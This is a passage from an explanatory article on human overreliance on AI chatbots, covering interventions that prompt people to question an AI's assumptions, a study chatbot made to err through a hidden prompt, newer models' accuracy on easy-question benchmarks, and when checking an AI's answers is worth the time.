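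One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task more mentally demanding. Doing both exercises brought no extra benefit and may have done harm.

People found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though the questions about assumptions worked better, so a company that chose between them by asking its users would have picked the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues on forcing people to think, in which the interventions that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

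Shaw and Nave advise people to form an answer before asking an AI. The plan exercise instead comes after the AI has done its work, and it gives people something specific to look for. Nobody has tried it on the Wharton puzzles, where asking "What does this answer assume?" might not help much, since a person who has accepted 10 cents may see no assumption to question.

### A chatbot that is rarely wrong

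The Wharton chatbot's errors came from the hidden prompt, so they don't represent the mistakes that GPT-4o, its underlying model, normally makes. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026), which tests an AI system called Jev, includes results that Hagendorff and colleagues published in 2023 for 150 new CRT-style puzzles. ChatGPT-4 solved 96% of them and almost never gave the intuitive wrong answer, while people solved 38%. GPT-3, an older model, solved 5% and gave the intuitive wrong answer on 80%, so the faulty Wharton chatbot behaved more like GPT-3 than like the models people were using by the time of the study.

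The film questions have become outdated in a similar way. Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on them in July 2026. All three models failed to identify the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the other questions correctly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, is a better guide to late-2026 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and on every close variant of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. The best models should err less often on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers built the set from questions that at least one recent model had already got wrong.

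In Wharton's Study 1, half the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people accepted about 40 wrong answers for every 100 times they asked it. With a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time, they would accept at most three, even if they stopped checking altogether. By the break-even calculation for Study 1, people would gain a lot from such a chatbot.

The share of errors that people accept could still rise. Someone who asks this chatbot seven questions has an 81% chance of seeing no errors, and so no reason to become suspicious. Jones and colleagues found that reliance tended to start high and fell only when people had evidence that the AI was wrong. In two of Vicente and Matute's three experiments, people who received no warning and saw mostly correct suggestions followed the wrong ones more often in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures than in the first.

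Checking also becomes a worse use of time as chatbots make fewer errors. If checking an answer takes 30 seconds, finding one error takes a minute on average when the chatbot is wrong half the time, and about 17 minutes when it is wrong 3% of the time. That is too long for a dinner recipe but may be worthwhile for a drug dose.

None of this has been tested directly yet. The AI was wrong half the time in the Wharton experiments, on one in six pictures in the tissue task, and almost always in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is still untested whether people would be as unwilling to say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right.

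The kinds of errors that remain will also matter. In Kelly and colleagues' results, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Anyone who looks at the photograph can catch that mistake. But if a chatbot gives the wrong make of car for a film the user only half remembers, the user can't detect the error just by thinking carefully about the answer.
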